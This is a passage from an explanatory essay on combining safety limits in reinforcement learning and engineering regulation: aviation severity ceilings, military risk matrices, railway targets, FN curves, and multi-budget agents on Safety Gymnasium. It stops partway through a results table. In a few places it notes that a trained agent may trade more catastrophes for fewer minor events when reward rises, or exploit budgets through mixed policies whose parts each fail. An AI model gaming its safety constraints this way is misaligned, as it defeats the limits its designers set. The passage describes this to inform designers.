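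The weights determine how much of one harm can be traded for another. With the illustrative weights, one catastrophe counts as much as 1,000 minor events. Suppose a policy has 8×10⁻⁷ minor events and 2×10⁻¹⁰ catastrophes per hour, which together use up the strict budget of 10⁻⁶ exactly. If a new version halves the minor events, it frees 4×10⁻⁷ of the budget, so the catastrophic rate can triple to 6×10⁻¹⁰ without changing the total. The agent will make this trade if it brings in more reward.

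The aviation table doesn't allow trades between severity classes. A manufacturer who eliminates every minor failure condition gains no extra allowance for catastrophic ones. The sum of utilisations allows trades, at a million minor events to one catastrophe, but its limit of 1 keeps every class within its ceiling. With a higher limit, or with weights that don't match the ceilings, a trade can take a class above its ceiling.

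Designers who add several costs together have to choose such rates, even when they don't think of them as rates. The piano benchmark *OmniPiano* multiplies each enabled cost component by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and compares the total with one limit per episode. The components include contact between the hands, motor power and risk to particular joints. If a task enables the first two, their coefficients determine how much less motor power an agent must use to offset one more collision between the hands.

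### The largest utilisation

One number can nevertheless reproduce the table exactly. Take the four utilisations and keep only the largest:

$$U(\pi)=\max_k\ \frac{p_k}{t_k}\le 1 .$$

The largest of four numbers is at most 1 exactly when all four are, so every compliant policy satisfies this constraint and no other policy does. The safety test in the CORMA paper uses the same measure.

| Policy | Largest utilisation, limit 1 | Plain count, limit 1.01×10⁻³ | Sum of utilisations, limit 1 | Sum of utilisations, limit 4 |
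|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of every ceiling | 0.2, passes | passes | 0.8, passes | passes |
| 90% of every ceiling | 0.9, passes | passes | 3.6, fails | passes |
| Only catastrophes, 4×10⁻⁹ per hour | 4, fails | passes | 4, fails | passes |
| Only catastrophes, 1.01×10⁻³ per hour | about 1 million, fails | passes | about 1 million, fails | fails |

The 2019 paper *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* proves a corresponding result for a list of constraints on expected discounted rewards. Under the paper's assumptions, finding a policy that satisfies every constraint amounts to solving a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the constraint on which that policy does worst, so a policy that satisfies the chosen constraint satisfies them all.

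In the game, the largest utilisation also differs from a weighted sum because its weights depend on the policy. The opponent in effect puts all the weight on one class, such as catastrophes if the policy causes too many of them, or minor events if it causes too many of those. Weights fixed beforehand can't change with the policy in this way, although an algorithm that adjusts them during training can come closer.

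The best policy can also depend on when the rewards are combined. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between combining several rewards into one number after averaging over many episodes, at the end of each episode, and at every step. A weighted sum leads to the same best policy in all three cases, but other measures may not. In the paper's example, an employer schedules three workers to handle toxic substances, and the best schedule depends on whether the calculation uses a day's dose, a month's dose or the long-run average.

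The largest utilisation only works if the averaging comes first. Suppose a designer instead computes it for each one-hour flight and then takes the average. A flight with one minor event scores 1/10⁻³, or 1,000, and a flight with one catastrophe scores a billion. If no flight has more than one event, the average score is

$$p_1\cdot\frac{1}{t_1}+p_2\cdot\frac{1}{t_2}+p_3\cdot\frac{1}{t_3}+p_4\cdot\frac{1}{t_4},$$

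which is the sum of utilisations again. The policy at 90% of every ceiling scores 3.6 and fails. The maximum has no effect within a flight, because there is only one event to choose from.

This is awkward for step-by-step learning algorithms, many of which rely on the Bellman equation. That equation splits the value of a situation into the reward for the next step plus the expected value of what follows. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a non-linear measure makes returns non-additive, which is incompatible with the equation. An agent can't work out how much one minor event adds to the largest utilisation without knowing the long-run rates of all four classes. For example, if catastrophes have the highest utilisation, a small rise in minor events adds nothing to it.

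The table remains easy to handle in theory. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes a policy by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there, which makes ordinary and constrained decision problems linear programs, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem. Dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind the Bellman equation, does not in general apply to non-linear problems, but the condition $U(\pi)\le 1$ is equivalent to four linear conditions, one for each class. A designer who writes them as four budgets has an ordinary CMDP and gains nothing in training by compressing them into one figure. The largest utilisation is more useful for reporting how close a finished policy comes to exceeding one of the table's limits.

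### Why no single cost will do

The straight line on the graph paper rules out weighted sums of the four classes. A short argument rules out every cost that adds up step by step, including those that also penalize the agent for flying fast or low.

Suppose policy A has 1.5×10⁻³ minor events per hour and no others, and policy B has 1.5×10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour and no others. Each exceeds one ceiling by 50%, so neither complies with the table. A mixed policy that follows A or B based on a fair coin toss before each flight has 7.5×10⁻⁴ minor events and 7.5×10⁻¹⁰ catastrophes per hour. These rates are 75% of their ceilings, so the mixed policy complies.

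Under any step-by-step cost, the expected total for the mixed policy is the average of the expected totals for A and B. If a single budget rejects both A and B, their totals are above $d$, so the average is too, and the budget must also reject the mixture. The table rejects A and B but accepts the mixture, so no single budget can reproduce its classification of the three policies.

A regulator might not want to approve an airplane that makes random choices. If the cost is a weighted sum of the four classes, the argument doesn't need randomization, because any other policy with the same rates has the same total cost. For arbitrary costs it does, because another policy with the same rates might incur different costs during the flight.

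*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the possible combinations of visit frequencies as a solid with flat faces and no dents, on which every reward is a linear function. A cost is also a linear function, so one budget makes one flat cut through the solid. Four budgets can make four cuts, and a single cut can't reproduce the corner where they meet.

The argument assumes that policies like A and B exist, which may not be true in some tasks. If every catastrophe came with exactly 10,000 minor events, limiting minor events to 10⁻⁵ per hour would limit catastrophes to 10⁻⁹ per hour, and one count would replace the table for those two classes. The designer would need evidence that this ratio holds for every policy the agent might learn, including ones unlike any human pilot's. A single budget is also enough if the agent could only ever exceed one of the ceilings.

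Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a related theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They show that a single reward, added up step by step, can rank all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward cannot rank policies by their worst reward, the counterpart of ranking them by largest utilisation, unless one of the rewards is always the lowest.

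Requiring a full ranking of policies is stricter than requiring a division into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so the theorem alone does not settle the question about budgets. It is also much stricter than requiring that one good policy be picked out. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward makes it optimal. A designer who already knew the right policy could write a reward to match, but would have little need to train an agent.

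Even that can be impossible when the best policy has to randomise, as it did with the delivery robot's two routes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a three-state example in which no fixed weights in the reward single out the policies that solve the constrained problem.

### The same choice in workplace air

Regulators of workplace air have had to choose between limiting a sum of ratios and limiting only the largest ratio. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) requires US employers to divide the concentration of each contaminant in a mixture by its own limit and add the results. The sum must not exceed 1. Two solvents, each at 60% of its limit, give 1.2, so the mixture is illegal even though either solvent alone would be legal.

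The formula comes from guidance by an association of industrial hygienists, which recommended the sum of the ratios as the default when there was no information to the contrary. The guidance made an exception for substances with independent effects, for example on different organs. A mixture of these ordinarily exceeds the limit only if at least one ratio is above 1, which means only the largest utilisation matters.

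The exception became the subject of a legal dispute after an inspector visited Senco Products in May 1979. The company received a citation for exposing employees to a mixture of three solvents, under a federal rule that had kept the sum but dropped the exception. In *Senco Products, Inc* (1982), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) decided that the rule could not validly apply to substances whose effects aren't additive. The record didn't show whether the effects of these three solvents were additive, so the commission sent the case back. Its chairman dissented, arguing in part that an employer who kept every substance within its own limit had no fair notice that it was breaking the law.

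Toxicologists can investigate whether two solvents damage the same organ, but whether to add across severity classes depends on what the ceilings are meant to limit. If the purpose is to limit a passenger's total risk of death, it makes sense to add the hazardous and catastrophic classes, weighted by the number of deaths, because a passenger has no reason to care which class a fatal accident belongs to. A flight crew's extra workload is harder to add to that total, and a separate ceiling avoids having to weigh it against deaths.

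## Risk matrices and frequency–fatality lines, and the charge that they are inconsistent

Engineers in defence, railways, medicine and the oil industry also match grades of harm with grades of probability. Many of their tables look like aviation's, but they don't all set a maximum probability for each grade of harm. In the US military's table, the severity and probability of a mishap determine who has to approve the risk, and an official with enough authority can approve any combination.

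### A table of signatures

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, covers defence systems from munitions to aircraft. Its latest revision, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is still active. Engineers assign each hazard a severity category based on what a mishap could cause.

| Category | Injury or illness | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
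| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Less than $100,000 |

A mishap falls into a severity class if it meets any one of that class's criteria, and the standard grades environmental damage in the same way. A single death makes a mishap catastrophic under this standard, whereas aviation's catastrophic class involves multiple deaths.

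Engineers then choose a probability level. The standard describes the levels mostly in words, and the US Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2017) attaches numbers to them, per flight hour or per flight. Together they give this matrix:

| Probability per flight hour | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10⁻³ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
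| Probable: 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A program manager can accept a Medium risk. Only the program executive officer can accept a Serious risk, and only the component acquisition executive, the service's senior procurement official, can accept a High one. A representative of the system's users must also agree to any Serious or High risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". Under the standard, engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and otherwise reduce them as far as cost, schedule and performance permit, but it contains no figure that a design must meet.

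The Air Force gives the example of a hazard that would destroy an aircraft with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. That is 10,000 times the civil ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition, but an official may still accept it. In a test programme of 100 flight hours, the chance of losing an aircraft is about one in a thousand. In a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year, the same hazard would destroy about one aircraft a year. Both cases fall in the same cell of the matrix, so the Air Force also requires an estimate of expected future losses before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

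The lowest probability level is too broad to serve as a ceiling. A catastrophic hazard at 9×10⁻⁷ per flight hour and one at 10⁻⁹ are both rated Medium, although the first is 900 times as likely. According to slides from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, a committee chose the boundaries for the previous edition. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where so low a probability seemed out of reach. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ also rests on rough assumptions, but it was at least derived from an accident rate.

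The matrix applies to one hazard at a time. If an aircraft has 20 independent catastrophic hazards, each at 9×10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the program manager can accept every one of them. Their total is 1.8×10⁻⁵, which would be a High risk if it came from a single hazard. At that rate, a fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would lose nearly two aircraft annually. Civil aviation's table also sets no limit on the number of failure conditions, but its ceiling for each one is about a thousand times lower.

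Programmes can also alter the matrix with formal approval. A US Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, merges the Medium and Low risk levels into one, which a squadron commander or director can approve.

### The railway targets

European railway law is much closer to aviation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets two design targets for the functions of technical systems. A failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, should occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a failure that could lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one. *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017) describes the resulting safety levels as similar to those of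 civil aviation. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* still lists harmonised design targets among the regulation's contents.

Each of these ceilings applies separately, so a signalling system with very few critical failures gains no allowance for catastrophic ones. The ceilings also limit what regulators can demand. Once a manufacturer has demonstrated the required frequency, the risk "does not have to be reduced further", which makes it easier for one country to accept equipment that another has already approved. A country can ask for a stricter figure only through a notified national rule that preserves its existing level of safety. A manufacturer may use a looser figure for a particular hazard if it shows that the existing level of safety would be maintained.

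Like the FAA's ceilings, the railway targets apply to individual functions, and the regulation forbids using them as overall targets for a country's railway. Jovicic explains that the railway system is too complex and diverse to set a single criterion for every contributor to safety. The figures cover random hardware failures in electrical and electronic equipment, and the regulation deals with design mistakes through safety and quality processes. Companies can avoid the targets by following a code of practice or comparing their system with a similar one already in use.

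### Multiplied scores

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a common method for ranking possible faults, already combines severity and probability into one number. Engineers score each fault for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, typically from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. A fault that could kill someone (10), occurs rarely (2) and is fairly easy to detect (3) gets a 60. A nuisance fault (3) that occurs often (7) and is equally easy to detect (3) gets a 63, so it takes priority over the potentially fatal one.

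Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such scores are only ordinal. They rank the grades without fixing the distance between them, so multiplying grades has no defined meaning. If the experts had labelled the worst severity grade 20 instead of 10, the grades would keep their order, but the deadly fault would score 120 and rank above the nuisance. The severity scale also combines annoyances, lost functions and safety failures.

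A weighted sum in reinforcement learning is better founded than an FMEA score, in which the trade-off between minor and serious harms depends on how someone happened to number the grades. A designer who gives a scuffed wall a weight of 1 and an injury a weight of 1,000 has at least stated how many scuffs equal an injury, and others can dispute the figure.

Some practitioners acknowledge the problem but still use the method. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses risk priority numbers to compare ways of checking individual patients' radiotherapy plans. It says the numbers are not a "quantitative or probabilistic measure of real-world risk" and recommends reading them only as comparisons under a common scoring scheme.

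Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, engineers add scores for severity, exposure and controllability. According to Krisper, these scales are roughly logarithmic, so adding the scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, which brings the result closer to expected harm. But the boundaries between grades are vague. One exposure grade covers situations that occur "a few times a year" and the next covers those that occur once a month or more, so it is unclear which grade applies to a situation that occurs every two months. Krisper notes that lowering the result by one grade can halve the development effort.

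### What risk matrices get wrong

In the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Two people can also rate the same hazard in opposite ways, because the categories leave room for judgement.

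Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an earlier edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, losing 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both kinds of spill count as frequent. Each small spill is negligible, so the first machine's risk is Medium. The larger spill is at least marginal, so the second machine's risk is High. The matrix therefore rates the second machine as the greater risk, although it leaks about a fifth as much fuel. The 2012 edition would rank them the same way, rating the first Medium and the second at least Serious.

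The example assumes that harm is proportional to the weight of fuel. If soil can absorb an ounce but ten pounds at once would poison a stream, the matrix may rank the risks correctly. Cox's charge that matrices misrank risks relies on frequency multiplied by severity as the correct measure, which is the expected-harm rule itself. The charge is strongest where people agree on how to measure severity.

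A second example shows how a matrix can be worse than guessing. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each at 0.5. It rates hazards Low if both values are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. Suppose also that frequency equals 0.75 minus severity, so more severe hazards are rarer. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so it is Medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. One with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45, so it is Low, with an expected harm of 0.135. Every Medium hazard has an expected harm below 0.125, and every Low one has at least 0.125. Using the matrix to pick the more harmful of a Medium and a Low hazard would therefore always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

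Severe hazards are usually rarer, partly because people work harder to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested whether this pattern makes risk matrices misleading, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet no infection rated Low had a higher expected harm than one rated Medium. However, the Low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They found the reversal Cox had predicted only after adding four artificial hazards, generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the problem is real but was limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

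Users can also introduce errors when they colour the cells. *Risk management*, an article in the oil-industry journal *JPT*, reports that most of the papers it reviewed contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

Only part of this criticism applies to aviation's ceilings. They are numerical, which removes much of the ambiguity about probability, and engineers don't use them to rank one acceptable condition against another. But they can still allow a condition with more expected deaths than one they rule out. Suppose a failure condition kills two passengers and the manufacturer classifies it as hazardous, which the FAA may accept. At 10⁻⁷ per flight hour it passes, with 2×10⁻⁷ expected deaths per hour. A catastrophic condition that kills three people at 5×10⁻⁹ per flight hour exceeds even the FAA's tolerance and fails, although its expected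 deaths are only 1.5×10⁻⁸ per hour, about a thirteenth as many.

### Frequency–fatality lines

Some regulators limit accidents by the number of deaths instead of using severity categories. They plot $F(n)$, the expected number of accidents per year that kill $n$ or more people, against $n$ on logarithmic axes. The system is acceptable if this plot, called an FN curve, stays on or below a limit line. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* reports that such charts are the most common criteria for societal risk among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams.

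TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university course text, gives the usual formula for the line:

$$F(n)\le\frac{C}{n^{\alpha}} .$$

Here $C$ is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and $\alpha$ is called the slope of the line. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare if the slope is 1, and a hundred times as rare if it is 2. The Dutch line for industrial installations has $C=10^{-3}$ per year and a slope of 2.

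| Deaths, at least | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ per year | 10⁻³ per year |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk-neutral and a slope of 2 risk-averse. A slope of 2 reflects the view that one explosion killing 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate fatal accidents. The line works like a table that sets a maximum frequency for every possible number of deaths, except that the classes overlap. An accident that kills 100 people also counts towards the limits for 1 and for 10.

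The Dutch line is a reference for the authorities, not a strict limit. They may allow an installation to exceed it if they justify the decision, and they must also justify accepting one that stays below it.

A slope of 2 can follow from a limit on the national total. Dutch flood-defence advisers proposed limiting the expected number of deaths a year plus three times its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the yearly total varies. Suppose the limit is 3, and the country has 1,000 independent installations, each with a probability $p$ per year of an accident that kills $n$ people. The standard deviation of the national total is about $n\sqrt{1000p}$. The expected number is much smaller when accidents are rare and large, so the condition becomes approximately

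$$3n\sqrt{1000\,p}\le 3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le\frac{10^{-3}}{n^2} ,$$

which is the same as the Dutch line. The steep slope comes from the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the size of an accident but only with the square root of its probability.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that FN lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, sets out the mathematics. If $C(n)$ is the limit line, the intolerability of a system is

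$$v=\max_n\frac{F(n)}{C(n)} ,$$

and the system is acceptable if $v$ is at most 1. This is the largest utilisation again, with a ceiling for every number of deaths in place of every severity class.

Their first complaint is that whether a system passes depends on a single point of the curve. Suppose a chemical plant has three possible accidents and must meet the Dutch line.

| Deaths | Frequency per year | $F(n)$ | Limit | $F(n)$ / limit | Expected deaths per year |
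|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01×10⁻⁴ | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 0.40 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.02×10⁻⁶ | 2.5×10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 2×10⁻⁵ |
| 200 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 2.5×10⁻⁸ | 0.80 | 4×10⁻⁶ |

The intolerability is 0.8 and is set by the largest accident alone, which causes less than 2% of the expected deaths. The smallest accident causes nearly 90% of the expected deaths, yet its frequency could double without changing the intolerability. An owner who wanted to lower the intolerability would have to spend money on the largest accident, even if the same money could save far more lives elsewhere in the plant. A regulator strongly averse to disasters might welcome that, but the aversion should be strong enough to justify the lives lost.

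The second complaint is more serious. Evans and Verlander require that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together must be just tolerable when their limits are added. Likewise, if both are intolerable, the combination must be too. They give two systems, each with the limit line $1/n$ per year. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, with 10 deaths each, and system 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, with 100 deaths each. Their scores are

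$$v_1=0.1\times10=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_2=0.01\times100=1 ,$$

so both are just tolerable. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths and 0.01 with at least 100, and the combined limit is $2/n$. The score at 10 deaths is 0.11 × 10/2, or 0.55, and at 100 deaths it is 0.01 × 100/2, or 0.5. The combined system therefore scores 0.55, where consistency requires 1.

Because of this gap, two systems that fail separately can pass when combined. If both systems had 1.8 times as many accidents, each would score 1.8, but the combination would score 0.99. A company could therefore get two unacceptable plants approved by presenting them as one site with a doubled limit.

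An expected-harm rule prevents this. Each original system causes one expected death per year. If the limit is one for each, the combined limit is two, and the combination exactly reaches it. With 1.8 times as many accidents, each system causes 1.8 expected deaths and the combination causes 3.6, so all three exceed their limits. Evans and Verlander therefore prefer to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. A regulator who especially dislikes large accidents can weight an accident with $n$ deaths by, say, $n^2$ and still get consistent verdicts, because the weighted harm of the combination is the sum of the weighted harms of its parts.

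When the limits on an FN line are added, a combination of two unacceptable systems can be acceptable. Combining two acceptable systems always gives an acceptable result, because if each system stays within its limits at every number of deaths, their combined frequencies stay within the combined limits.

### Two failures that pass together

Severity ceilings behave the same way. The coin toss between policies A and B in the argument against single costs is Evans and Verlander's example in another form, because averaging two systems gives the same score as adding both the systems and their limits. With only the utilisations of the two classes, the comparison is as follows:

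| | Utilisations | Largest, limit 1 | Sum, limit 1 | Sum, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5, fails | 1.5, fails | 1.5, passes |
| System B | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5, fails | 1.5, fails | 1.5, passes |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75, passes | 1.5, fails | 1.5, passes |

A budget on the sum treats A, B and the mixture alike. Changing the weights doesn't help, because under any linear budget the mixture's total is the average of A's and B's totals, so if the mixture is within the budget, A or B must be too.

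The ceilings limit average rates rather than the risk of each individual flight. The mixture causes fewer events than the table permits in both classes, so it satisfies someone who wanted to limit those two rates. The ceilings still look irrational from the standpoint of expected harm, because the regulator would reject whichever policy the coin selects and so should also reject the mixture before the toss.

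Whether that is enough depends on why the ceilings exist. Suppose a town's fire brigade and hospital each have capacity for two factories. A type A factory causes 1.5 times its share of the fires the brigade can handle and no injuries, while a type B factory causes 1.5 times its share of the injuries the hospital can handle and no fires. Two type A factories overload the brigade, but if the town replaces them with one of each type, both services can cope. Separate limits make sense here because harm rises steeply once a service has more work than it can do. But a second fatal crash in a year kills as many people as it would have without the first. A ceiling on crashes therefore has no such threshold to protect, and Evans and Verlander's objection applies in full.

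The objection matters more for trained agents than for factories. Operators don't run a chemical plant by choosing between procedures at random, but a training algorithm with several budgets may find that a mixed policy earns the most reward, as it did for the delivery robot. If every policy in the mixture would fail on its own, a designer should know that before deploying the mixture. Requiring a policy that doesn't randomise won't always help, since an agent can alternate between two ways of behaving according to the time of day or some other irrelevant detail.

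### Replies on behalf of ceilings

Combining different kinds of harm into one expected-harm figure requires agreement on how much each kind counts relative to the others. Evans and Verlander's example avoids this difficulty because it counts only deaths. Even with deaths alone, regulators have to decide whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 in separate accidents, and frequency–fatality lines with slopes of 1 and 2 reflect different answers.

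Ceilings reduce this problem without removing it. MIL-STD-882E puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category, so the same level of official can accept either at the same probability, though this does not mean the Department of Defense values a life at $10 million. Aviation's hazardous class similarly includes both an overloaded crew and a few passenger deaths. People who write these tables have to decide which harms belong in the same class, and the ceilings they set imply how much more they want to avoid one class than another. But the ceilings do not give operators a rate at which they may trade one class of harm for another.

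Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects to averaging on moral grounds, because multiplying probability by severity leaves out who imposes a risk, who bears it and whether they agreed to it. Hansson's example is a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population exceed the total harm to health, but whose neighbours bear all the health risk and receive only a small share of the benefits. Comparing totals would justify the factory without addressing why the neighbours should accept the danger. Hansson proposes that everyone have a right not to be exposed to such risks by others, which society may normally override only when doing so is in the exposed person's own interest.

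This is a strong argument against relying on expected harm alone, but it doesn't favour severity classes, because a ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is also an average over many flights and people. A policy could meet every aviation ceiling while concentrating the remaining risk on one village near an airport. To protect the villagers, a regulator needs a limit on the risk to each person or at each place.

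Dutch policy has such a limit. For new houses and schools near hazardous installations, the probability that a person who is always at that location dies in an accident must not exceed 10⁻⁶ per year, regardless of the FN curve. A limit per person isn't sufficient either. TU Delft gives the example of a car defect that has a 10⁻⁵ probability per car of killing someone each year. A thousand such cars cause 0.01 deaths a year and ten million cause 100, although the risk to each owner is the same. For flood defences, it recommends calculating an acceptable failure probability separately from the risk to individuals, the risk to society and economic cost, then applying the strictest of the three. Expected harm is counted in the economic cost.

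The practical argument for ceilings is that engineers can check them separately. A team that designs train doors can compare its failure rate with the railway target without knowing the failure rates of the brakes or signals. Using an expected-harm total for the whole train would require all of these rates, and a change to the brakes could alter how safe the doors had to be. Concorde's regulators abandoned a total for a similar reason, and Jovicic considers one for the whole railway unachievable.

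Separate checks also keep well-measured risks apart from poorly measured ones. Suppose service records show that minor events are at 40% of their ceiling, while the estimate for catastrophes ranges from 1% to 1,000% of theirs. The two utilisations then sum to anywhere from 0.41 to 10.4. With separate ceilings the overall verdict is just as uncertain, but the engineers know that minor events need no further work and that they should collect better evidence on catastrophes. Hansson adds that a rational decision-maker should allow for the experts being wrong, and for people outside the field that possibility may be most of the risk. Neither a ceiling nor a total corrects a wrong estimate. A designer can use ceilings and a total together, as the Air Force does when it asks for expected losses as well as a position in the matrix, and can use the total to choose between designs that already meet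 every ceiling.

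## Safety Gymnasium: one benchmark cost split into its parts

Safety Gym, OpenAI's 2019 set of simulated robot tasks, reports a separate cost for each kind of object a robot should avoid, but its standard test limits only a combined cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained an agent with a separate budget for each of these costs, so split and combined budgets can be compared on the same tasks.

### What the benchmark counts

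In Safety Gymnasium, a robot drives to a series of goals, presses the right buttons or pushes a box, depending on the task. The floor is cluttered, and its layout changes in every episode. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through but should avoid. Vases are small blocks that it shouldn't touch or move. Some tasks add fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, or wrong buttons. By default, each kind of cost is 1 on a step where the robot does the corresponding unsafe thing and 0 otherwise.

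The software can combine these costs by adding them or by recording a 1 whenever any of them is above zero. Ray and colleagues used the second method in their experiments, so a robot that is already inside a hazard incurs no extra cost for hitting a vase on the same step. Their budget was 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe behavior of any kind on an average of 2.5% of steps. They rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that keeps to it, regardless of reward.

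Ray and colleagues don't explain why they combined the costs. They come closest when defending a different choice, scoring a training run by its average cost per step, where they write that equal sums of costs "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". If so, adding the costs together loses little information, and the assumption is reasonable for circles and blocks in a simulator.

Another of their arguments supports separate limits better than a combined budget. They prefer constraints to a trade-off between objectives because a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. Under a combined budget, a robot that has already passed that point for hazards can reduce its hazard cost further and then hit more vases without exceeding the budget.

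Safety Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, kept the single combined cost and the limit of 25. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call it the most widely used safe-learning benchmark for continuous control, where an agent sets speeds and forces. When OpenAI released Safety Gym, it hoped that measures of safety would eventually enter developers' own tests and perhaps government standards. A regulator who adopted the combined cost would have no separate limit on any particular kind of accident.

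### An agent with three budgets

In CarGoal2, a small car drives to one goal after another among many hazards and vases. The task's single cost combines time inside hazards, contact with vases and movement of vases (called vase velocity in the benchmark). Moghimi and Ávila Pires's multi-constraint agent has a separate remaining-budget input, cost critic and multiplier for each of these three parts.

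The remaining-budget input is a running count of unsafe steps that starts at minus the budget. With a budget of 15, it starts at −15, reaches −5 after ten unsafe steps, and turns positive once the car exceeds the budget. The agent receives this number along with its sensor readings, so it can take a shortcut while it has budget left and drive carefully when little remains.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires explain the value of such a count with a small example. At each step, an agent can either stop and end the episode or continue and add 1 to its total. Its goal is to maximize the total while keeping the average at 1 or less. Every step looks the same, so an agent without a memory has to choose at random. If later steps count almost as much as earlier ones, its best choice is to continue with a probability of about one half. Half of its episodes then end with a total of 0, a quarter with 1, and a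 quarter with 2 or more. An agent that can see its running total continues once and then stops, so its total is 1 every time.

Each training episode starts with a budget for each of the three costs, drawn independently at random between 0 and 30. This teaches the agent to handle many combinations, so a designer can pick the budgets after training.

A critic is a neural network that predicts the total that will follow an action. Ordinary critics predict its average, but this agent's critics predict a spread of possible totals, in the form of 100 quantiles. They need the spread because the constraint concerns only the amount by which an episode goes over budget. If $C$ is the total cost of one kind in an episode and $b$ is its budget, the constraint is

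$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-b,\,0)\big]\le 0 .$$

Suppose the budget is 25. An agent whose cost is 20 in every episode has no excess. An agent whose cost alternates between 10 and 30 has the same average cost but an expected excess of 2.5.

Each multiplier rises when completed episodes show an excess. Since an excess can't be negative, a multiplier updated by the excess alone could never fall, and an agent that drove badly early in training would become permanently overcautious. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore subtract a tolerance of one millionth from the excess, so the multiplier falls slowly while the agent stays within budget. The multiplier also depends on the starting budget, because enforcing a budget of 5 usually takes a larger multiplier than enforcing a budget of 25.

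### Results on CarGoal2

They trained the agent five times, for three million steps each time, and tested every trained agent for 1,000 episodes at each setting. The first column lists the budgets for hazards, vase contact and vase velocity, in that order. The other columns show averages per episode.

| Budgets | Return | Total cost | Hazards | Vase contact | Vase velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
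| 0, 0, 0 | −0.33 | 4.30 | 2.66 | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| 15, 0, 0 | 1.78 | 3.94 | 2.92 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
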